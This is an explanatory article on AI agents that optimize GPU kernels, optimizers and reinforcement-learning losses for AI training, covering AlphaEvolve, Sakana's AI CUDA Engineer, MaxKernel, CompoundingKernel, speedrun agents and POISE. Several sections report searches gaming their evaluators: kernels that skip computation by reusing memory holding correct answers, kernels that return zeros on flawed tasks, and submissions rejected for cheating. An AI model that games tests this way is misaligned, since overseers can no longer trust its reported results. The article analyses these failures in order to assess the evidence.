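Novikov and colleagues collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve's evaluator measured the running time on half of them, using real TPU chips. The researchers kept the other half to test whether the heuristic worked on shapes outside the search, which guards against meta-overfitting. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic did, and Google now uses the new heuristic to train Gemini. The researchers give one average for all kernels, without separate figures for the two halves.

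The 23% and the 1% together show how much of Gemini's training time the old kernel had taken. If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 18.7%. With $s$ for its share of the training time,

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \approx 5.3\%$$

If "23% speedup" means instead that the running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share of training time is 4.3%. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be about 2% to 8%. The calculation also assumes that the average speedup holds for the mix of shapes in Gemini's training. On the central estimate, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

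### The attention kernel

AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the operation that lets a language model use information from other parts of a text. It edited code that a compiler had generated from FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. The compiler had already optimized this code, and its format is meant for debugging, not editing. AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel by 32% and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs by 15%. These gains did not shorten training, because the code runs finished models.

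The tiling heuristic decides only how the kernel divides up its work, so a bad heuristic makes the kernel slow but doesn't change the mathematical operation. A bad edit to the attention code could change the operation itself, so the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### The same result, up to rounding

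The search for a kernel $k$ that replaces a function $f$ is roughly

$$\min_k\; T(k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |k(x) - f(x)| \le \text{tolerance for every test input } x$$

where $T(k)$ is the running time. Only the outer loop pursues this goal. The finished kernel minimizes nothing and just computes $f$. A training run that uses it still lowers the same loss with the same optimizer, so it heads for the same result and gets there sooner.

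The tolerance is necessary because chips round numbers. On a chip that kept three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Different tile sizes can add up the same products in a different order, so even a correct kernel may give slightly different results. Over a long training run, these differences can change the final weights, but they don't change what the model is trained to do.

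A search that rewards speed can also exploit the tolerance by using less precise arithmetic. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Amazon's system for writing GPU kernels. The kernel computed gradients for part of an image model. An early version was 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed every official test, but failed on some additional input sizes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the sums. The corrected version was only 4.17 times as fast, although later versions reached 15.20. Training a model with the early version could have introduced inaccurate gradients, even with the loss and optimizer unchanged.

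### Gemini speeding up the training of Gemini

Gemini models in AlphaEvolve wrote the heuristic that now speeds up Gemini's training, so a model is helping to build its successors. The measured saving was small, at 1% of training time, or one day in a 100-day run. Ten successive savings of 1% would shorten the run by just under 10%, but they could not all come from this kernel, which took up only about a twentieth of the time.

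Faster training does not by itself make the next Gemini better at writing kernels. Google would have to use the saved time for something that does, such as longer training or more experiments. Novikov and colleagues find that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, but they call the gains so far "moderate" and say that each turn of the feedback loop takes months.

AlphaEvolve's other improvements to Google's infrastructure were similar in size. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future TPU, but standard design software found the same simplification independently.

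The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1%. Optimizing the kernel had previously taken several months of dedicated work, but took days with AlphaEvolve. People still chose the kernel, collected the shapes and defined the score.

Novikov and colleagues also suggest a more direct loop, in which the next model learns from the results of AlphaEvolve's searches. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with other models in *Kernel-Smith*. They ran an AlphaEvolve-style search, picked out the edits that had sped up kernels the most, and trained a model to make such edits. In the same kind of search, this model achieved a higher average speedup than Gemini 3.0 Pro or Claude 4.6 Opus on KernelBench, a standard set of GPU tasks. The maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for running language models, have accepted code from the project.

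### The flaw in the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's system of the same name, which starts from code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Language models translate this code into a CUDA kernel, and an evolutionary search then tries to speed it up. Each prompt in the search includes up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, to show the model what has helped. The best kernels go into an archive and serve as examples for related tasks. Producing one kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

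The team tested the system on KernelBench's 250 tasks. In 186 of them, the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. A few kernels appeared to be at least 50 times as fast, and the team announced speedups as high as 10 to 100 times (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). All the kernels computed a network's outputs but not its gradients, so they were useful for running models but not for training them.

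Some of the speedups were not real. The evaluator was supposed to compare each kernel's output with PyTorch's, but a flaw in how it handled memory let some kernels avoid this check. Qu and colleagues trace the problem to memory reused from the PyTorch computation. If the memory for a kernel's output still contains the correct answer, the kernel can pass without computing anything, which also makes it extremely fast.

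Outside users found the flaw by examining kernels from the set of about 30,000 that Sakana had published with their scores. They could hardly have found it so quickly without this release. One of them posted about it on 20 February 2025, the date on Sakana's report. Lange and colleagues then closed the loophole and added an account of it to the report, writing that it affected a small percentage of cases.

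This failure doesn't require a language model to intend to cheat. A model can mistakenly write a kernel that skips part of its work, and a search that ranks kernels by speed will keep that kernel if the check misses the mistake. AutoML-Zero's best program also depended on a quirk of its evaluator, which never called Learn during testing, but that program was a real improvement in accuracy, whereas here the score improved without any improvement in the kernel.

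### Flawed tasks

Many KernelBench tasks were themselves easy to exploit, so repairing the evaluator's code was not enough. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports results for an improved version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks.

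In some tasks, the correct outputs were tiny. If every correct output is below the tolerance, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. Other tasks gave almost the same output for different random inputs, or compared the kernel with needlessly slow PyTorch code. Some tasks contained redundant operations. A kernel that skips them still gives the right answer, but the resulting speedup is weak evidence of how well the system writes kernels.

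Sakana's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting conditions and input sizes and measures its speed in more than one way. It also covers gradient computation, which is relevant to training. The new system sped up the computation of outputs by up to 2.5 times, and that of gradients by less.

Language models now also screen kernels before the tests on real hardware. The model that checks for numerical errors was right 73% of the time, which is accurate enough to save computing time by discarding bad candidates but far too low to certify a kernel as correct.

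The problem extended beyond Sakana. According to Qu and colleagues, a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench in 2026 lowered the best model's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

### MaxKernel and expert-written code

By 2026, writing kernels had become a common task for AI agents, which run their own tests and decide what to try next. At the MLSys 2026 conference, a team from the University of Washington won prizes in three categories of a kernel contest with 245 submissions. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that coding agents wrote every line.

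Google also turned AlphaEvolve into a commercial product. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers supply working code and the measures the system should use to improve it. Defining a good target can be a large part of the work. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, spent many months defining theirs.

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) presents Google's more specialized system for its own TPU chips. The system first writes tests from the original code and freezes them, so the agents writing kernels can't weaken them later. Gemini 3.1 Pro then plans a change, writes the kernel, corrects it until it compiles, and tests it. If the kernel passes, the system tunes its tile sizes and records where the kernel spends its time. It uses these measurements to plan the next change.

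The evaluation used the 50 tasks of *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark that five of the MaxKernel researchers helped create. When Gemini wrote 100 independent kernels for each task, it produced a correct one for only 10 of the 50. A typical run with five rounds of feedback solved 48. Taking the best kernel from five such runs solved all 50, with an average speedup of 1.62 times over Google's standard compiler. This average counts any slowdown as no change, and only 34 of the 50 kernels were faster than the compiler's code.

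Human experts had already written kernels for eight of the tasks. The table gives speedups over the compiler, using the best of five runs for MaxKernel.

| Operation | Expert's kernel | MaxKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
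| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Geometric mean | 2.43 | 2.69 |

(The paper's introduction gives the means as 2.02 and 2.32, but the individual results match the figures in the table.) MaxKernel won four comparisons, lost three and tied one, so it was roughly level with the experts. Neither sped up plain matrix multiplication much, where the compiler's code was apparently already close to the best possible.

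The result most relevant to training concerns Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer in the language model Qwen3-Next. MaxKernel cut the time for computing the layer's outputs and gradients from 84.5 to 18.0 milliseconds, a 4.7-fold speedup. Most of the gain came from the gradients. The time for the outputs fell from 17.1 to 10.5 milliseconds, which leaves a drop from about 67 to 7.5 for the gradients, a roughly ninefold speedup. However, the baseline was code that relied on the standard compiler, not a kernel written by an expert. For a different layer that already had an expert's kernel, MaxKernel reduced the time by only 8.7%.

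MaxKernel's tests also allow errors larger than tiny rounding differences. For most tasks, each output may differ from the correct value by 0.01 plus 1% of that value. For three tasks, the limit is 0.1 plus 10%, so a kernel could return 2.3 where the correct answer is 2 and still pass. Wang and colleagues chose loose limits because TPUs often calculate with low-precision numbers. But passing such a test is weak evidence that training with the kernel would go exactly as before.

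### CompoundingKernel

Amazon's CompoundingKernel is one of the strongest systems of late 2026. On 11 November it ranked first on three public leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Nvidia with 235 problems taken from real models. Its kernels passed the official tests on all 235. On the 209 problems in those leaderboards, they were on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's optimized PyTorch baseline.

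SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel by how close it comes to the limit of the hardware. If $t_b$ is the baseline's time, $t_{\text{sol}}$ the shortest time the chip could possibly need and $t_k$ the kernel's time, the score is

$$S = \frac{t_b - t_{\text{sol}}}{(t_k - t_{\text{sol}}) + (t_b - t_{\text{sol}})}$$

With a baseline of 10 microseconds and a limit of 2, a kernel that takes 4 microseconds scores $8/(2+8) = 0.8$. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the limit gives 1. The limit also helps expose cheating, since a kernel that appears to beat it has probably skipped some of the work.

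Each problem has a controller, an agent that reads an archive of all the correct kernels found so far. It chooses one to improve, or decides to start from scratch, and writes an instruction for another agent, which writes and tests a new kernel. All the agents run on Claude Opus 5.5 and never see the official scores. People approved changes to the system, decided which kernels to submit, and assigned more agents to problems where Amazon was close behind the leader.

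The controller can pursue a design that is slower at first. In one search, the best kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when the controller requested a new attention component that used newer features of the chip. The first version was only 1.52 times as fast as the baseline. The next agent found why it was slow and raised the speedup to 7.10. A third agent combined the new component with the best kernel so far and reached 13.97, and the search eventually reached 27.36.

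The gradient steps behind DiscoRL could not have made such a detour through a slower design, because each step has to look like an improvement. Here an agent worked out why the new design was slow and fixed it, which is much closer to what an engineer does. But the detour may not have been necessary. The best kernel that did not descend from the slow version reached 24.87, and only 7% of the kernels in that search were outside that version's line of descent.

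A controlled comparison also gives little sign that the controller chooses especially well. Qu and colleagues compared it with a fixed formula for picking the next kernel to improve. After 24 hours, the controller was ahead on 35 of 38 problems, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it was better on 15 problems and worse on 23.

The number of attempts depended heavily on how fast the system could measure kernels. Early on, agents queued for GPUs that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU even while its code was compiling. After a restart that fixed this and several other problems, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels an hour.

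These measurements also have to be trustworthy. When the benchmark's creators ran their own agents, they rejected 14.5% of the submissions for cheating. CompoundingKernel's search also produced kernels that relied on cheats, and the team added checks to block them before submitting anything. The typical kernel has about 7,000 lines, which makes checking it by reading impractical, so the system tests promising kernels on unusual input sizes and extreme values. These tests can't prove that a kernel is correct on every input. For a time, the system's own scorer also accepted kernels that had not run all the required tests, and some of the best results got worse once the team corrected it.

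## Agents that redesign optimizers and reinforcement-learning losses in 2026

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents a training program, GPUs and days to work, and let them decide which experiments to run. The best agent found changes that let a small language model train in a sixth fewer steps, and other systems proposed new losses for reinforcement learning. Most of the gains came from combining and tuning ideas people had already published.

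### The optimizer speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Its original track ranks entries by training time and lets entrants change almost anything about the training program. In a newer track, run by Muon's co-inventor Keller Jordan, everyone trains the same 124-million-weight model on the same data. Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text.

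The score does not include how long each step takes, so an optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps would win even if every step took twice as long. Because the final loss varies with the random seed, entries must pass a statistical test over several runs. Most entries start from Muon.

### Agents that could read the public records

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which the AI company Prime Intellect ran two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. By mid-May, Claude Code had reached the speedrun's target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

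Both agents could read other people's entries, including proposals the competition had not yet accepted. Claude Code's first run reached 3,100 steps partly by using Contra-Muon, a variation on Muon that a person had just posted. It found the post only because Prime Intellect had restarted it after it stopped working. In a thank-you note to the competition's contributors, Claude Code called that person's work the backbone of its final recipe.

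Prime Intellect also tried a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The agents wrote up many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The record therefore came from combining known methods and tuning their settings, which the agents did well. They rarely tried removing anything. When Prime Intellect had them prune the best recipe and retune some of its settings, it improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been making it worse.

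The agents also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would avoid. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. A novel idea that failed may therefore have been good but tested with the wrong settings, so the novelty experiment is only moderate evidence that the agents' ideas were poor.

People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but some interventions mattered more. For example, the agents did not understand at first that they should keep improving after beating the initial mark of 3,500 steps.

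### 153 runs without the internet

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, each on eight GPUs. The agents started from a tuned Muon baseline that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result claimed by then, which was still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600 steps.

To claim a record, an agent had to train with its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that, with this margin, the chance of passing by luck is roughly one in a thousand. The table gives the best run for six of the models.

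| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days used | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point could be due to chance. Part of its final lead comes from running three times as long. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

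GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May but only 3,234 in August, a worse result. The comparison isn't controlled, since in May it also had more time, occasional human help and Claude Code's results. Still, the decline is consistent with the agent having depended heavily on other people's ideas.

Even without internet access, the models still had what they had learned in training. Almost all of them arrived at the same winning ideas, including limits on the size of weights and updates, a learning rate that stays high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs.

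The better models differed mainly in running better experiments. Weaker models rejected ideas after testing a single seed, or mistook their own bugs for evidence that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 lost a useful normalization twice this way. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone and found some pairs that helped. The Lion search could find this kind of improvement only by keeping useless lines of code until a later mutation made them useful.

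Agents in more than 40 runs also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes more precisely by giving both the same seed.

### An idea that worked only on paper

One of Kimi K3's experiments shows how an agent can reason from a mechanism to a proposal. Muon evens out the strengths of a matrix's directions by repeatedly applying a polynomial, which changes each strength $x$ to

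$$ax + bx^3 + cx^5$$

With the usual coefficients, 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, a strength of 1 becomes 0.70 after one application. After six applications, strengths that started between 0.02 and 1 range from 0.68 to 1.13. Kimi K3 wrote a small program to search for better coefficients and found a set that brings all those strengths within 0.1% of 1.

Kimi K3 rejected the new coefficients because they gave a loss of 3.2890 in actual training, compared with 3.2868 for the old ones. If the acceptance test's margin really corresponds to a one-in-a-thousand chance, losses vary between seeds by about 0.0013, so this difference could easily be noise unless the two runs shared a seed. Either way, making Muon's arithmetic almost perfect had no visible benefit.

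Kimi K3 calculated the new coefficients to achieve its stated goal, so its reasoning clearly affected the proposal, unlike the thoughts GPT-4 wrote before its preference losses. But the goal was wrong, or at least unimportant, and only the training run could show that.

### Other evidence from speedruns

In 2025, agents had trouble even reproducing improvements that people had already made. Zhao, Magka and colleagues built *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) from 19 successive records in the original track, and gave agents hints of varying detail about each. The best agents recovered less than half of the human speedups. Fable 5's 82% a year later is much higher, but not directly comparable, because the 2025 agents had to implement particular changes to a whole training program, while Fable 5 could use any optimizer recipe that worked. Intology, another company, gave agents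 about 2.7 days and no internet on a similar task, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

An April 2026 note by METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, helps to judge whether a lack of new ideas is unusual. Its author, assisted by Claude Code, classified all 77 records in the original track up to March 2026. Together they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Records that imported a published technique contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations a factor of 3.0 and ideas invented in the competition only 1.6. (These factors multiply.)

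Human progress in the speedrun also came mostly from existing ideas, though people did invent some new ones, including Muon. Inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones. Four records credited an AI agent together with a person, and all four imported or adapted known ideas. METR points out that this hardly distinguishes them from a random sample of recent human records. One agent did notice that the compiled program was silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

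In June the company Recursive announced a system that runs many lines of research in parallel and reuses what it learns. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results on two training benchmarks and one kernel benchmark. On the original speedrun track, the time fell from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist (2026). The other training benchmark allows a fixed time on one GPU and measures bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of new text. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives the system's score as 0.9109, compared with 0.9372 for the best community entry.

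Both improvements are about 3%. Starting from a plain model trained with AdamW, the system also lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. The system could change the whole training program in these tests, so the scores do not separate the effect of better optimizers from that of other changes, such as a better network.

### POISE and its archive of diagnoses

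Speedrun agents change the optimizer but not the loss. POISE, a system from Fudan University, searches for better reinforcement-learning methods for training language models. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started the search from GRPO, a widely used method for teaching models to solve maths problems.

For each problem, GRPO has the model write several answers, eight in this case, and gives each answer a reward $r_i$. It then computes an advantage, which sets how strongly training should make that answer more or less likely:

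$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward of the eight answers and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If one answer is correct (reward 1) and seven are wrong (reward 0), the correct one gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

POISE keeps an archive in which every algorithm has its proposal, code, training curves, test scores and a written diagnosis of what went right or wrong. One round of the search goes like this:

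1. The system picks parent algorithms from the archive. It considers their scores, how different they are, and an estimate of how much their descendants might improve.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the parent's diagnosis, other archive entries and sometimes published research, and writes several proposals.
3. A screening step picks the most promising one.
4. Gemini writes the code, and the system checks that it matches the proposal.
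5. The system trains a model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 maths problems and tests it.
6. Gemini compares the results with the parent's and adds a diagnosis to the archive.

The main search tested GRPO and 63 variants. The table shows the successive variants that led to the best one. "Overall" is a weighted average of six maths tests, and AIME25 is a set of 30 hard competition problems.

| Algorithm | Main change | Overall | AIME25 problems solved |
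|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | starting point | 47.8 | 8 |
| RF-GRPO | dampens unusually large updates | 48.1 | 10 |
| BN-GRPO | divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch | 44.2 | 8 |
| AV-GRPO | goes back to one standard deviation per problem, with stricter format rules | 50.9 | 11 |
| VM-AV-GRPO | computes statistics only from answers in the right format | 52.5 | 13 |

The diagnoses did shape the proposals. After BN-GRPO failed, Gemini concluded that dividing by a batch-wide number had drowned out rare successes on hard problems, and AV-GRPO was its correction. But the correction was less new than it sounded. AV-GRPO uses what POISE calls the analytic variance, the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward:

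$$\sigma^2_{\text{analytic}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i r_i^2 - \mu^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. The two sides are always equal, so this is GRPO's own variance in another form. AV-GRPO also sets a minimum for $\sigma$, but a larger $\sigma$ can only make the advantages smaller. For the same rewards, it never pushes harder toward a rare success than GRPO does. The explanation fits the improvement over BN-GRPO but not the improvement over GRPO. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that AV-GRPO changed several things at once, including the format penalty, and that their explanations are hypotheses.

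### The formula of the best variant

VM-AV-GRPO calls an answer valid if it has the required format. With $V$ as the set of valid answers to a problem, and two smoothing constants $a$ and $b$, it computes

$$\mu_V = \frac{\sum_{i\in V} r_i + a}{|V| + a + b}, \qquad \sigma_V = \sqrt{\mu_V(1-\mu_V)}$$

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_V}{\max(\sigma_V, \sigma_{\text{floor}})} \text{ for valid answers}, \qquad A_i = A_{\text{floor}} \text{ for invalid ones}$$

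The fixed value $A_{\text{floor}}$ is a strong penalty. In AV-GRPO, invalid answers could pull the average down so far that a valid but wrong answer counted as better than average. Leaving invalid answers out of the average fixes this.

The smoothing constants also change the advantages. Suppose both are 1 and all eight answers are valid. If one is correct, $\mu_V = 0.2$ and $\sigma_V = 0.4$, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. GRPO would give the correct answer 2.65, which pushes the model toward it more strongly. If all eight are wrong, each gets an advantage of about −0.33 instead of GRPO's zero, so the model learns to avoid all of them.

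Another branch of the search had tried fixed penalties for groups in which every answer was wrong. According to POISE, such penalties push the model away from its answers without giving it a direction to move in. The best variant contains a mild form of this penalty, but a final rule adds some direction by dividing a wrong answer's advantage by the ratio of its length to that of the average valid answer, with the ratio limited to between 0.5 and 2. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones. A wrong answer half the average length gets double the penalty, and one twice the average length gets half.

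To see what GRPO itself optimizes, let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a problem. With many answers per problem, and ignoring GRPO's limits on how far the model may move, the expected update follows

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\bigl(2\arcsin\sqrt p\bigr)$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the problems instead of the average success rate. A small gain at $p=0.02$ counts about 3.6 times as much as the same gain at $p=0.5$. VM-AV-GRPO keeps this emphasis on hard problems up to the limit set by $\sigma_{\text{floor}}$, and also favors the right format and discourages short wrong answers. In the main search, the outer loop measured only whether the final answers were correct, not format or length.

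### How much of POISE's gain is real

The evidence for the best variant is weak. The Overall score, which rose from 47.8 to 52.5, also guided the search. The model did not train on the test problems, but the search chose among 64 algorithms by their results on them, so the best variant's score is probably too high. Xia and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

Most of the gain also comes from six problems. AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 problems each and a weight of 0.2 each, so each extra problem solved raises Overall by 0.67 points. VM-AV-GRPO solved five more problems than GRPO on AIME25 and one more on AIME24, which accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points. On the three largest tests, it scored 1.2 points higher than GRPO, 0.4 lower and 0.1 lower.

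On the AIME sets, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will therefore be credited with it with probability $1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%$. With ten such problems in the set, the number solved would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 across repeated tests of the same model. Separate training runs would add variation. A rise from 8 problems to 13 would be fairly good evidence of improvement in a single planned comparison, but not for the best of 63 variants. About 24 of the 63 variants beat GRPO, which is roughly what one might expect if most changes made little difference or did some harm.

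Xia and colleagues also looked at parents that the search chose in the same round, comparing each parent's score with that of its best later descendant. In 26 of 50 pairs, the parent with the lower score had the better descendant. They see this as a reason to keep weak parents with potential. But the scores predicted which parent would have the better descendant only about as well as a coin flip, so they may simply be noisy measurements.

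A second, smaller search gives better evidence that POISE responds to its instructions. Xia and colleagues asked it in plain language for algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy. Of ten variants, six produced shorter answers, and four of those also scored higher than GRPO. The best, DACE-GRPO, cut the average length by 29% and had an Overall score of 51.7. It rewards brevity only among correct answers, and more strongly on problems the model usually solves.

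The accuracy figures have the same weakness as before, but the 29% drop in answer length is harder to attribute to chance. The proposals also changed with the request, as an informed proposer's should under the causal test. The changes did not always work, though, and another variant in this search more than doubled answer length.

### OPTScientist's optimizer

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in four roles to design optimizers. One suggests a hypothesis, one writes candidate optimizers, one tests them and one reviews the results. The candidates are programs in a small language made of optimizer parts, and a compiler rejects any whose parts don't fit together, such as one that applies a matrix operation to a single number.

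The winner, RS-MR, modifies Muon in two main ways. It first rescales every row of the averaged gradient to the same length, and only then evens out the strengths. Suppose the averaged gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Muon's update and the update with rescaled rows are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.67 \\ -0.67 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.92 & 0.38 \\ -0.38 & 0.92 \end{pmatrix}$$

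Muon's version leaves the direction of the large first row almost unchanged, but turns the second row, which points along (0, 1), by about 42 degrees. With rescaling, both rows turn by about 22 degrees. This idea was already public. MuonEq, which the speedrun agents picked up from another entrant in May, also normalizes before evening out the strengths.

RS-MR then divides the matrix into blocks and shrinks the update in any block where it disagrees with the newest gradient, or where gradients have disagreed with their running average. The gates that do this follow an existing method called MAGMA. A third part divides the update by

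$$1 + 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{rms}(m^2)}{0.1}\right)$$

where $m$ is the averaged gradient, rms is a typical size and $\sigma$ maps 0 to one half. Gradients in language-model training are usually tiny, so this number stays close to 1.15. If so, the part does little more than lower the learning rate by 13%.

On a language model with 1.1 billion weights, RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte against Muon's 0.8029, an improvement of 0.6%. It was ahead at every check during training and needed only 0.4% more memory for its stored averages. But the researchers ran each optimizer once and chose RS-MR using the same benchmark on which they report its result. The nine runners-up from the search also beat Muon, so RS-MR's lead is less likely to be luck. AdamW scored 0.8984, far behind Muon. Benchmarks with careful tuning found much smaller gaps between the two, so the human-designed optimizers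 here may have had poor settings.

It is also unclear how much the four roles contributed. The main text attributes RS-MR to the complete four-role process, but the appendix lists it among programs discovered by OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

### RLDiscover and searches that ban familiar methods

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to edit five parts of a reinforcement-learning program, including the value estimates, the losses and the exploration rule. The model first changes one part at a time and later several together. In tests on 26 combinations of a task and a standard algorithm, it found a better program for all 26. Early tests that use little compute reduced the compute needed for evaluation to about a fifteenth.

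The largest reported gain, a 363-fold increase on a robot task, is not very informative because the starting program scored almost nothing, with an average return of 5. The evolved program averaged 1,825, with a standard deviation of 1,875 over three seeds. When the search started from strong open-source programs, it improved scores on all nine tasks tested, but the median gain was only 2.6%. The final choice among five candidates used the same three seeds as the published scores, so some of the smaller gains may be luck.

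The discoveries that recurred across tasks are more convincing. In 16 of 17 tasks with SAC, an algorithm for continuous control, the best program replaced the squared-error loss for training value estimates with one that limits the influence of large errors. One such loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Statisticians have used it since the 1960s.

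This replacement changes what the network learns. If the correct answers are 0, 0 and 3, the best single prediction is 1 under squared error but 0.5 under a Huber loss that becomes linear at an error of 1. A network trained with the Huber loss will tend to underestimate the value of rare large rewards. Like DQNReg's extra term, this bias can make training more stable.

Some programs were too closely fitted to their own task. Li, Ge and colleagues tested four of the programs on eight other movement tasks. Three improved performance on most of the tasks, but the fourth, which changed its behaviour at fixed step counts, improved performance on only two.

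In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) sought more novel rules by forbidding the standard ways of learning values, including the bootstrapping that DQN and DiscoRL rely on. GPT-5.2 produced rules that learn a model of the environment, plan a few steps ahead and train the policy on those plans. On a swimming task, the best rule scored 248, against 95 for the best standard method, but on a walking task it scored 1,604 against 4,595. These scores come from the best point in each training run, and the new rules often performed worse afterwards.

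The ban worked better than the novelty check in the speedrun, perhaps because it ruled out particular methods and left the rest of the literature available. Sygkounas and colleagues still describe the results as new combinations of known mechanisms, not fundamentally new kinds of update.

### What laboratories have disclosed

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company thinks this could become possible soon.

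The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much of the training method it has designed, because code for a data pipeline or an internal tool counts the same as code for a new loss function. Google's 2025 disclosure about AlphaEvolve was narrower but more informative, since Google named one component, the tiling heuristic, and reported how much time it saved in training Gemini.

Laboratories also test whether their models could do such work. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original speedrun on a single GPU for less than a day, and Anthropic has its models optimize the training of a small model on ordinary processors. These tests measure what a model can do in a small experiment, not whether the laboratory used any of its ideas to train the next model.

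## How much the language model, the selection and the people contribute

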